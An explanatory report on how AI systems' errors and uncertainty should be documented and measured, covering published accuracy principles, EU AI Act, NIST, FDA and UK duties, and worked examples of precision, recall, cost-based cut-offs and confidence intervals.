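# Reporting an AI system's errors and uncertainty, and measuring its accuracy where it is used

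## What the accuracy principle asks for

Accuracy, in the broad sense that AI principles use, is how well a system does its task. Since about 2016, researchers, professional societies and public bodies have published many lists of principles for artificial intelligence, and some make accuracy a duty for the people who build or run a system. They have to look for and record its errors, tell others how uncertain its outputs are, and show how well it works where people actually use it. The duty applies to simple formulas that rank teachers as much as to large machine-learning models.

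Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues (2016) gave an early wording of the principle in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. They wrote that developers should "identify, log, and articulate sources of error and uncertainty" in the algorithm and its data, so that people can work out the expected and worst-case consequences and prepare for them. The thirteen authors, most of them at universities, wrote for developers and product managers. They listed accuracy as one of five principles, along with responsibility, explainability, auditability and fairness.

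The document is undated, but a working group drafted it in July 2016 at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016) printed the draft in the seminar's report, *Data, Responsibly*. The draft had seven principles, and this one had the same wording but was called "Error and Uncertainty". By 17 November, when Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) published *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* in MIT Technology Review, the list had five principles and this one was called "Accuracy".

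The older name was arguably better, because the principle doesn't require a high score. A system that is right 70% of the time can satisfy it if its developers know where the errors come from, have told the people concerned and have planned for the damage. Without those steps, even a system that is right 99% of the time can breach it.

Diakopoulos (2016), in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes software that writes thousands of company earnings reports each quarter for the Associated Press. A quick web search turned up thousands of machine-written articles that later needed corrections. Some of the mistakes were trivial, such as where a company is based, but others were not, such as a report that a company had missed earnings expectations when it had beaten them. Diakopoulos asks whether the root cause was bad data, a faulty inference or sloppy engineering. A correction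 notice doesn't identify the source of the error, so someone has to trace it. Logging the source then lets the next engineer see that the same fault keeps returning, and articulating it means telling editors and readers what sort of mistake to expect.

### The guiding questions and first steps

Under each principle the authors put questions for developers to answer in a Social Impact Statement. Developers write the statement at the design stage, revisit it before and after launch, and make it public when the system goes live. For accuracy there are four questions:

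- What sources of error does the system have, and how will the developers reduce their effect?
- How confident are its decisions?
- What are the realistic worst cases for individuals and for society?
- Have the developers checked where the data came from and whether it is true, and have they considered other sources?

The most general of the five first steps is to assess what errors could occur and how they could harm users.

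A sensitivity analysis measures how much uncertainty in a system's inputs affects its outputs. In its simplest form, developers take a set of real cases, change one input by about the size of its likely error, run the system again and count the outputs that change. Suppose a lender's system uses declared income, which is typically off by 10%. If changing every income by 10% reverses one decision in 200, errors in that field matter little. If it reverses one in eight, the lender needs to improve its income data before its model. Diakopoulos and Friedler trace mistakes to errors in the input data and statistical uncertainty in the outputs. This kind of sensitivity analysis covers only the first, so it misses cases where the model is wrong even though all the input data are correct.

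Another step is to check the data by hand. Developers draw a random sample of their input or training data, verify each record, and publish the error rate they find. The sample has to be random because results from a hand-picked one can't be generalized to the rest of the data. The authors want this done before anyone uses information derived from the data. Otherwise errors carry over: a wrong birth date leads to a wrong age, and then to a wrong eligibility category. The published figure measures errors in the data, not in the decisions. If 4% of records are wrong, the share of wrong decisions may be much higher or much lower, depending on which fields are wrong and how much the model relies on them.

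Developers should also set up a process for people to correct errors in the input data, the training data or the decisions themselves. Diakopoulos makes a similar proposal on commercial grounds, arguing that users who can inspect and dispute wrong labels improve the data for everyone. Such a process also adds to the error log, since many mistakes are visible only to the person they affect. Finally, developers should decide how to communicate the uncertainty, or "margin of error", of each decision.

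The authors left some of their terms "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles would fit many kinds of system. As a result, the accuracy principle contains no threshold, no sample size and no format for the log. Someone judging compliance can check that a log exists, that the developers published a data error rate and that users get some statement of uncertainty, but cannot tell from the principle alone whether an error rate is acceptable. A reader of the accuracy entry could also miss two closely related demands that appear under other headings. Error rates and error types for different groups of people come under fairness, and monitoring after launch comes under responsibility. The OECD lists the document in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, with a disclaimer that it neither vets nor endorses the entries.

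### Other versions of the duty

Most sets of AI principles have no accuracy principle. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent documents for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and found accuracy in seven of them (19%). The figure may understate interest in accuracy, since a document can address some of the same concerns under reliability or safety. Of the documents that include the principle, some treat accuracy as a goal and others as a process that continues for as long as the system runs.

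Whether accuracy is a goal or a process affects what counts as compliance. A good enough test result before launch is sufficient if accuracy is a goal, but if it is a process, the team must keep checking and recording accuracy afterward and would be in breach if it stopped, even if the score never changed. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues take the process view, since they want developers to revisit the impact statement after launch.

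The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), defines accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Where occasional errors are unavoidable, the system should be able to indicate how likely they are. This means building part of the error reporting into the product instead of leaving it all to the developers' documentation. The requirement is ambiguous, because a single overall error rate and a separate likelihood for each output would both seem to satisfy it. The group's pilot checklist is more specific. Developers are to ask what level *and definition* of accuracy their use case requires, what harm inaccurate predictions would do, and whether they have a way to tell when the system is making too many of them.

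The engineers' association IEEE put more weight on use in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019). Under its principle of effectiveness, anyone who creates or operates a system has to show with evidence that it works and suits its purpose. This demands more than a record of errors, because a team can document every error of a system that was never suited to its job. The document recommends that creators choose valid and meaningful measures, make the results easy for users, safety certifiers and regulators to obtain, and explain how to respond to them. Operators should follow that guidance so far as their circumstances warrant. Measurements based on a sample should include an allowance for sampling error, such as a confidence interval (a range that probably contains the true value). Anyone interpreting the results should consider the objectives and circumstances of the deployment. Creators should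 also make it possible to combine results across deployments, so that a maker of driverless cars, for example, has figures for each vehicle and for the fleet.

The later *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, settles the ambiguity in the European text. It says that systems should indicate their confidence in each output and that people should step in when that confidence is low. It also calls for a log of errors found and fixed, and holds organisations responsible for the whole system as deployed in a specific context, not only for its parts.

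Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets or helps people game the system. Diakopoulos answers that car makers publish crash-test results without publishing how they engineered the car, and that in most cases error rates and test results inform the public better than source code would. Baeza-Yates and Matthews accept that secrecy can justify giving access only to qualified people, but not that it excuses failing to acknowledge and repair errors. A harder problem is that none of these documents is binding. Diakopoulos does not expect organisations to publish embarrassing figures voluntarily, so he looks to regulation. The EU AI Act has since turned part of the duty into law, and the US standards agency NIST has included it in a voluntary framework.

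### The basic terms, with an example

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month, and 5% are incomplete because, for example, a payslip or signature is missing. The office buys an AI system that reads each application and flags those it classes as incomplete, so that caseworkers can write to the applicants straight away. The vendor tested the system on 500 files, half of them incomplete, and it correctly classified 92% of the complete files and 92% of the incomplete ones.

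The vendor can truthfully advertise the system as 92% accurate in the narrow sense, because 92% of its outputs are correct. In the broad sense, accuracy is how well the system does its task, which here is to help the office find incomplete applications early. The system can score well in the narrow sense and still fail at that task, for instance if its flags reach caseworkers after they have opened the file.

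To score the test, somebody had to decide which of the 500 files were incomplete. Those decisions are the *ground truth*, the answers the tester treats as correct, and they can be wrong. Two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether a blurred bank statement counts as a missing one. Diakopoulos cites work by Shilad Sen and colleagues on this problem. Labels from anonymous online workers may work well for widely shared knowledge but poorly for other kinds, so researchers have to consider who will rely on the labels and what kind of knowledge the task involves.

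A system that sorts cases into two classes can be wrong in two ways, and the cost falls on different people.

| | System flags the file | System does not flag the file |
|---|---|---|
| **File is incomplete** | Correct: the office asks for the missing paper | *False negative*: the gap goes unnoticed and the claim stalls later |
| **File is complete** | *False positive*: the applicant gets a request for papers already sent | Correct: the claim moves on |

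False positives can do more harm than an unnecessary letter. Diakopoulos recounts a case in which a system in Boston classed a man's driving licence as fraudulent, and he could not work until the authorities had sorted it out. Developers can usually tune a given classifier to make fewer errors of one type, but only by accepting more of the other, and Diakopoulos calls the choice of balance a value judgement. Baeza-Yates and Matthews write that a false negative can be much worse than a false positive in some areas of health care, while in criminal justice a false positive may put an innocent person in prison. They add that the best operating point is "rarely the one with maximum accuracy".

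Two measures distinguish the error types. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system finds, so the vendor's 92% on incomplete files is a recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true, which here means the share of flagged files that are actually incomplete. Caseworkers will notice precision first, because they see the flags but not the misses. *Prevalence* is the share of cases that have the condition. It is 5% at the office but was 50% in the test set the vendor built.

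A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The vendor's 500 files would become a benchmark if other vendors tested their systems on them with the same scoring rule. The *deployment setting* is the situation in which the system is used, including the users, inputs, equipment, procedures and stakes. At the office, this includes the age of the scanners, the minutes a caseworker has for each file and the applicant whose rent depends on the payment. *Performance in context* is how well the system and its users do the task together in that setting. The vendor's test did not measure this because no caseworker took part.

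The phrase "margin of error for each decision" conflates two kinds of uncertainty. *Output uncertainty* is how likely a particular output is to be wrong. A flag on a file with no signature page may be nearly certain, while a flag on a file with a blurred scan may be close to a guess. A system can attach a confidence figure to each flag, which is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right at that level of confidence. *Measurement uncertainty* is how far a measured score may be from the true level of performance. The vendor's 92% comes from 500 files, and another 500 of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different number. Testing 5,000 files would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not make the flag on the blurred scan any more certain or account for differences between the office's applications and the vendor's files.

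## What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts a direct accuracy duty only on high-risk systems. If the benefits office in the earlier example were in the EU, its vendor's legal duties on accuracy would therefore depend on what the system did. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways a system can be high-risk. Either its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, law enforcement and public services, or the system is a product, such as an MRI scanner, or a safety part of one, and needs an outside safety assessment under the product laws in Annex I.

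Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, provided they don't profile people. A tool that only checks whether a payslip is attached would probably be exempt. The vendor would have to document why the tool is exempt, but would not have to declare an accuracy level. The tool would lose the exemption if it also scored how likely each applicant was to qualify.

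The main US framework on AI accuracy is voluntary, though US medical-device law is binding. The United Kingdom has no AI statute like the EU's, and its regulator bases accuracy duties on data protection law.

### Who the AI Act binds, and from when

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current definitions of "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that builds a triage tool and runs it under its own name is both. Providers have most of the Act's accuracy duties.

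The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for Annex I products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were late. Papers from before the summer of 2026 therefore give outdated dates. For instance, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say fines start in August 2027.

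A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A vendor that makes its first sale in November 2027 could keep selling the same product for years without declaring its accuracy under the Act. The 2024 text set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

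Makers of Annex I products face further uncertainty about how far the AI Act's requirements will apply to them. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including Article 15, which covers accuracy. The amending regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into a separate regime for that sector.

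### What a provider must show before sale

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the wording of the main duty and its new dates. High-risk systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions that come with the system to state its accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Accuracy has a broad meaning here, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the Commission warned the standards bodies not to confuse it with statistical accuracy.

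Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to give deployers the accuracy level that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. For example, a provider that knows blurred scans lower its system's recall must disclose this as well as the figure for clean scans. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate", and give deployers the information they need to interpret the output.

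Annex IV lists what goes into the technical documentation, the file that a provider keeps for the authorities. For accuracy, the file should contain:

- the metrics, and an explanation of why they suit this system
- the main characteristics of the test data
- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the overall accuracy expected for the intended purpose, and the accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used.

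Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups without the qualifier "when appropriate", so an authority may see a breakdown that the deployer never gets. A deployer that wants this breakdown should ask for it in the contract. Small and mid-sized companies may fill in a simplified form instead of the full file, but they must reach the same level of accuracy.

Articles 9 and 10 affect how far the declared figure can be trusted. Article 9 requires providers to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering pass mark after seeing the results. Article 10 requires data sets, including test data, to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, to the extent that the purpose requires it. A test set built from one country's forms would therefore be hard to defend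 for a system sold in another. However, the Act does not require a trial at each customer's premises. The "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use, but only as the provider describes them.

### What happens after sale

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring and let deployers check the system's operation. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs differ from the error logs that Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues called for. An event log can show, for example, that the system flagged file 4,112 as incomplete at 10:32, but someone still has to check whether it was.

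Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and, where they control the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the provider. They don't have to calculate an error rate unless the instructions call for one, so monitoring will tend to be vague if the instructions are. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority.

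Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a template for the plan, but the European Union has replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk deadline. A later section covers monitoring methods.

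Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Reports normally go to the national authority. If the same company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the report usually goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Most wrong outputs fall well below the threshold for a serious incident. A system could misclassify hundreds of benefit claims a month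 without causing a reportable incident, although a pattern of errors that discriminated against one group could be reportable.

The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 are best read as starting on the same dates as the postponed high-risk rules. The legislators did not postpone these two articles themselves, but the articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk were postponed. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

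### Why the Act has no pass mark

The Act sets no minimum accuracy, which is typical of EU product law. Legislators state the result a product has to achieve and leave the technical detail to standards, so the law doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

A single number would also work badly across such different tasks. Suppose the Act required 95% accuracy in the narrow sense. Only 5% of the benefits office's applications are incomplete, so a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate and pass, while the vendor's system, at 92%, would fail. Requiring a minimum recall instead would avoid this problem, but the right minimum is surely different for finding a missing payslip and finding a tumour.

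Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that accuracy depends on context, but they object that the provider chooses the metrics, how to balance them, the data to measure them on and the acceptable score, and in most cases also assesses its own compliance. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each involves a judgement about whose errors matter. Leaving the details to standards has worked for many traditional products, but they argue that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates for AI and that standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions. They fear that providers will fall back on the kind of test researchers use to rank models, which doesn't show whether any model is good enough for the job.

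The case for leaving numbers out of the AI Act seems right, but it doesn't rule out numbers for particular tasks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked with such numbers. Before a 2018 trial of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, Abràmoff and colleagues specified that it had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. The system reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The AI Act doesn't prevent European standards for single uses from setting similar requirements.

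Until such standards exist, the main check on a provider's judgement is that the provider must put it in writing. An authority can read the reasons in the technical file and reject them, but the applicant whose claim stalled has no general right to see that file.

### Where the standard and the benchmarks stand

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. Using one is voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this "presumption of conformity" takes effect only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission made its formal request in May 2023, according to its Joint Research Centre.

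The draft European standard prEN 18229-2 is no longer the accuracy standard, though many guides still describe it that way. It was still called "Accuracy and robustness" in February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The working group had finished reviewing comments and was about to send the draft to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, gave Part 2 the title "Transparency" and listed no accuracy part.

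Accuracy has since become a separate project, prEN 18229-4. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, it began on 4 August 2026, the same day as a companion project on robustness. The entry for the accuracy part has a planned document number but no draft. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, though the summary below it describes transparency.

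CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies in charge, had hoped to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to meet that date. One of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, failed its first vote when the public enquiry closed in January 2026, with 1,288 comments. But CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. It therefore took legal effect about eight and a half months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, the enquiry on the accuracy standard would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for the standard to take effect by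 2 December that year, so providers would be unwise to wait for it.

The benchmarks are even less certain. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, writing in 2026, could not tell whether anyone was developing the benchmarks or what form they would take. Documents on evaluation methods for language and computer-vision systems are being developed. They may help with measurement, but are unlikely to settle how well a system must perform for a given use.

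### General-purpose models

When a vendor builds a product on another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the AI Act requires that company to give the vendor enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If the product is high-risk, the vendor must still establish the accuracy of the finished system.

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to be in this category. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers can be fined for breaching them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until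 August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories' evaluations should have internal validity (the result reflects what the test was meant to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test environment) and reproducibility. Independent outside evaluators should normally take part. These standards are demanding, but they concern severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A company can follow the chapter in full without showing how often its model makes everyday errors, such as misreading a payslip.

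### United States: a voluntary framework and a device regulator

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and open to any organisation. It consists mostly of outcomes to aim for, and the most relevant here are under the heading "Measure".

Under Measure 2.3, organisations should demonstrate performance, qualitatively or quantitatively, "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and document the measures they used. The benefits vendor would test its system on ordinary applications, with about 5% incomplete and the office's usual scan quality. Under Measure 2.5, organisations should show that the system is valid and reliable, and document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions in which they developed it. The vendor would have to note any conditions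 it had not tested, such as handwritten forms. Measure 2.4 adds monitoring once the system is in production.

The framework also recommends pairing accuracy figures with realistic test sets and details of the test method, and considering how people and the system perform together. It addresses context more directly than Article 15, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy level either, and NIST doesn't check who follows it. Other laws can still give it some legal weight. Texas's AI statute of 2025, for example, offers a defence to companies that find a violation through their own internal review and substantially comply with NIST's companion profile for generative AI or a similar framework.

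By law, makers of most higher-risk medical devices need FDA clearance or approval before sale, and the agency reviews evidence of how each device performs in its specific intended use. After sale, the law also requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days. As with the EU's incident rule, a gradual fall in accuracy can go unreported because no single case stands out.

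The FDA's documents on measuring AI devices in use are more tentative. In draft guidance of January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to describe in their applications how they would monitor performance after sale. That September it asked the public for practical ways to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices and detect declines. It warned that changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and user behaviour can affect performance. The request covered metrics, data sources, triggers for a response and how clinicians interact with the device, and the agency made clear that it was not setting expectations. Neither document created a general duty to measure accuracy continuously, though the FDA can attach monitoring conditions to individual devices.

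### United Kingdom: two meanings of accuracy

British data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is roughly how often a system's answers are correct. The ICO says in its guidance on AI and data protection that a system does not have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply with the legal accuracy principle.

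The ICO's reason is that many AI outputs are informed guesses about a person, and organisations should record them as guesses. Suppose the benefits system wrongly flags a complete file. A record stating "software flagged this file as probably incomplete" would be true, but one stating "application incomplete" would be false, and the applicant could ask the office to correct it. The ICO also recommends recording which system made the inference and any flaws later found in the system or its data.

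The law separately requires organisations to process personal data fairly, so careful labelling does not excuse a bad system. For inferences about people, the ICO takes this to mean that a system must be "sufficiently statistically accurate" and must avoid discrimination. The ICO, like the EU, does not set a number for "sufficiently". It recommends more detailed measures than a single overall score, and regular checks after launch. Its work on generative AI adds that the accuracy required depends on the purpose: a tool that summarises customer complaints needs to be more accurate than one that invents story plots, which can get facts wrong.

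### Duties, evidence and dates

| Duty | Duty-holder | Evidence expected | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and declare an appropriate accuracy level (EU AI Act, Arts. 13 and 15) | Provider of a high-risk system | Levels, metrics and circumstances that affect them, in the instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Justify the metrics (Annex IV) | Provider | Technical file with signed test reports and accuracy for relevant groups | Same dates |
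| Record events (Art. 12) | Provider builds the function; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Same dates |
| Monitor use (Art. 26) | Deployer | Checks based on the instructions; notices to the provider | Same dates |
| Monitor after sale (Art. 72) | Provider | Monitoring plan and analysed performance data | In practice, same dates; Commission guidance due 2 September 2027 |
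| Report serious incidents (Art. 73) | Provider | Report within 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | In practice, same dates |
| Evaluate models with systemic risk (Art. 55) | Provider of the general-purpose model | Documented evaluations and adversarial tests; the code of practice is one voluntary route | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
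| Show performance in conditions like those of use, and document its limits (NIST Measure 2.3 and 2.5) | Any organisation that adopts the framework | Test results, methods and known limits | Voluntary; available since January 2023 |
| Report harmful device events (US device law) | Device manufacturer | Reports to the FDA, generally within 30 days | In force |
| Keep personal data accurate and process it fairly (UK data protection law) | Organisation that decides how the data are used | Outputs labelled as inferences, their origin recorded, evidence of sufficient statistical accuracy | In force |

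## Choosing error measures and stating their margin of error

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the provider's four choices (metrics, balance, measurement and acceptable score) with software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They begin with an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program calling every mole harmless could score about the same across the whole population.

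### What each metric counts

Accuracy in the narrow sense counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary referral as one error each. A developer who reports only that figure treats them as equally harmful, perhaps unintentionally. Recall doesn't count false alarms, which cause healthy patients worry and extra appointments, and precision doesn't count missed cases, which can leave a cancer untreated.

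At the benefits office from the earlier example, how accurate the system appears depends on the metric. Suppose it makes errors at the same rates as in the vendor's test, catching 92% of incomplete files and wrongly flagging 8% of complete ones. Of the month's 10,000 applications, 500 are incomplete, and the system catches 460 of them. It also wrongly flags 760 of the 9,500 complete applications. Caseworkers therefore get 1,220 flags, of which 460 are right, a precision of 38%. In the vendor's test, which had 250 files of each kind, 230 of 250 flags were right, a precision of 92%.

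| Measure | Vendor's test, 50% incomplete | Office, 5% incomplete | Program that never flags, at the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Recall | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Precision | 92% | 38% | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 92% | 92% | 50% |
| F1-score | 92% | 53% | 0% |

Precision falls because complete files outnumber incomplete ones by 19 to 1 at the office, so even a low error rate on complete files produces hundreds of false flags. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*:

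precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the success rates on complete and incomplete files. The program that never flags anything scores only 50%, but the system that leaves caseworkers to sort through 760 false flags still scores 92%. The *F1-score*, which combines precision and recall, drops to 53% because of those false flags, but that number alone doesn't show which kind of error lowered it. Another common measure, *AUROC*, is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen incomplete file a higher score than a randomly chosen complete one. It measures how well the system ranks files but doesn't show where the office should set the cutoff for flagging them.

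### Weighing one error against another

Drawing that line means trading recall against precision. Developers often combine the two in an F-score, with a parameter, β, that sets their relative weight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that β acts non-linearly. This makes it hard for developers to choose a value of β, even if they know how much more recall matters than precision, and hard for outsiders to infer that judgement from the score.

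It is easier to put a cost on each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a case is positive (a melanoma, or an incomplete file), C_FN the cost of missing a positive case and C_FP the cost of a false flag. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the case alone then costs *p* × C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to:

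flag when *p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed melanoma is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the cut-off is 1%, so the software should refer a patient whose mole has a 3% chance of being cancerous. Most of the patients it refers will then be healthy, which is appropriate given how much worse it is to miss a melanoma. But the rule depends on the probabilities being right. If files that the system rates at 10% are incomplete only 2% of the time, it will flag far too many files.

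The office can also use the relative harm of the two errors to decide whether to use the system at all. Each month, the system produces 760 false flags and 40 misses, while flagging nothing would produce 500 misses and flagging everything would produce 9,500 false flags. The system does less total harm than either alternative as long as a miss is between about 1.7 and 218 times as harmful as a false flag. If a stalled claim does nine times the harm of an unnecessary letter, the system is clearly worth having, even though its precision is only 38% and it is less accurate than a program that flags nothing.

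Every cut-off implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if nobody states it. Under the rule above, a developer who leaves the cut-off for melanoma at 50% is acting as if a missed cancer were no worse than an unnecessary referral. Some ethicists would reject any such ratio because it assumes that a number can express how a patient's death compares with a clinic's time, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues take that objection seriously. It is a better reason for showing the errors separately than for refusing to name a ratio, because people with other values can then apply them. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on using language models to screen research papers, recommends that evaluators publish the full confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong outputs of each kind. For the office, the matrix contains 460, 40, 760 and 8,740, and anyone who disagrees with how the vendor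 weighted the errors can redo the sums from these four numbers.

### The margin of error on a score

The standard error is the typical amount by which a score varies from one test sample to the next. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items, here the vendor's 500 files, it is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 1.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 89.6% to 94.4%. If the vendor repeated the test many times with fresh files, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true level. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error in brackets beneath every score, along with the number of questions.

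The margins are wider for the figures the office needs most, recall and the false positive rate. Each is based on 250 files and has a margin of about 3.4 percentage points. The false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6% to 11.4%. Even with recall fixed at 92%, this means precision at the office could be anywhere from about 30% to 51%.

The simple formula breaks down on small tests. A system that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty after 20 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 test results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which with *z* = 1.96 is:

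(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 89.3% to 94.1% for the vendor's 500 files, so the choice of formula hardly matters at that sample size.

Many developers use the *bootstrap* instead. They draw 500 files at random from their 500, putting each one back before the next draw, so some files appear more than once and others not at all. They score that set, repeat the process thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The method works for almost any metric, including an F-score, but it can't make up for a small sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all simulations of small tests, and strongly advises against them for tests with fewer than 100 items. Miller considers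 them unnecessary for a plain average over many questions.

Few published benchmarks come with a margin of error. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and found two, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, with intervals for the choice of test items. None of the ten broke down the variation due to prompt wording.

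The formulas for an interval also assume that the items are a random sample from some population. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data. Without random sampling, the formulas still produce an interval, but it is hard to say which population it describes.

### Files that come in groups

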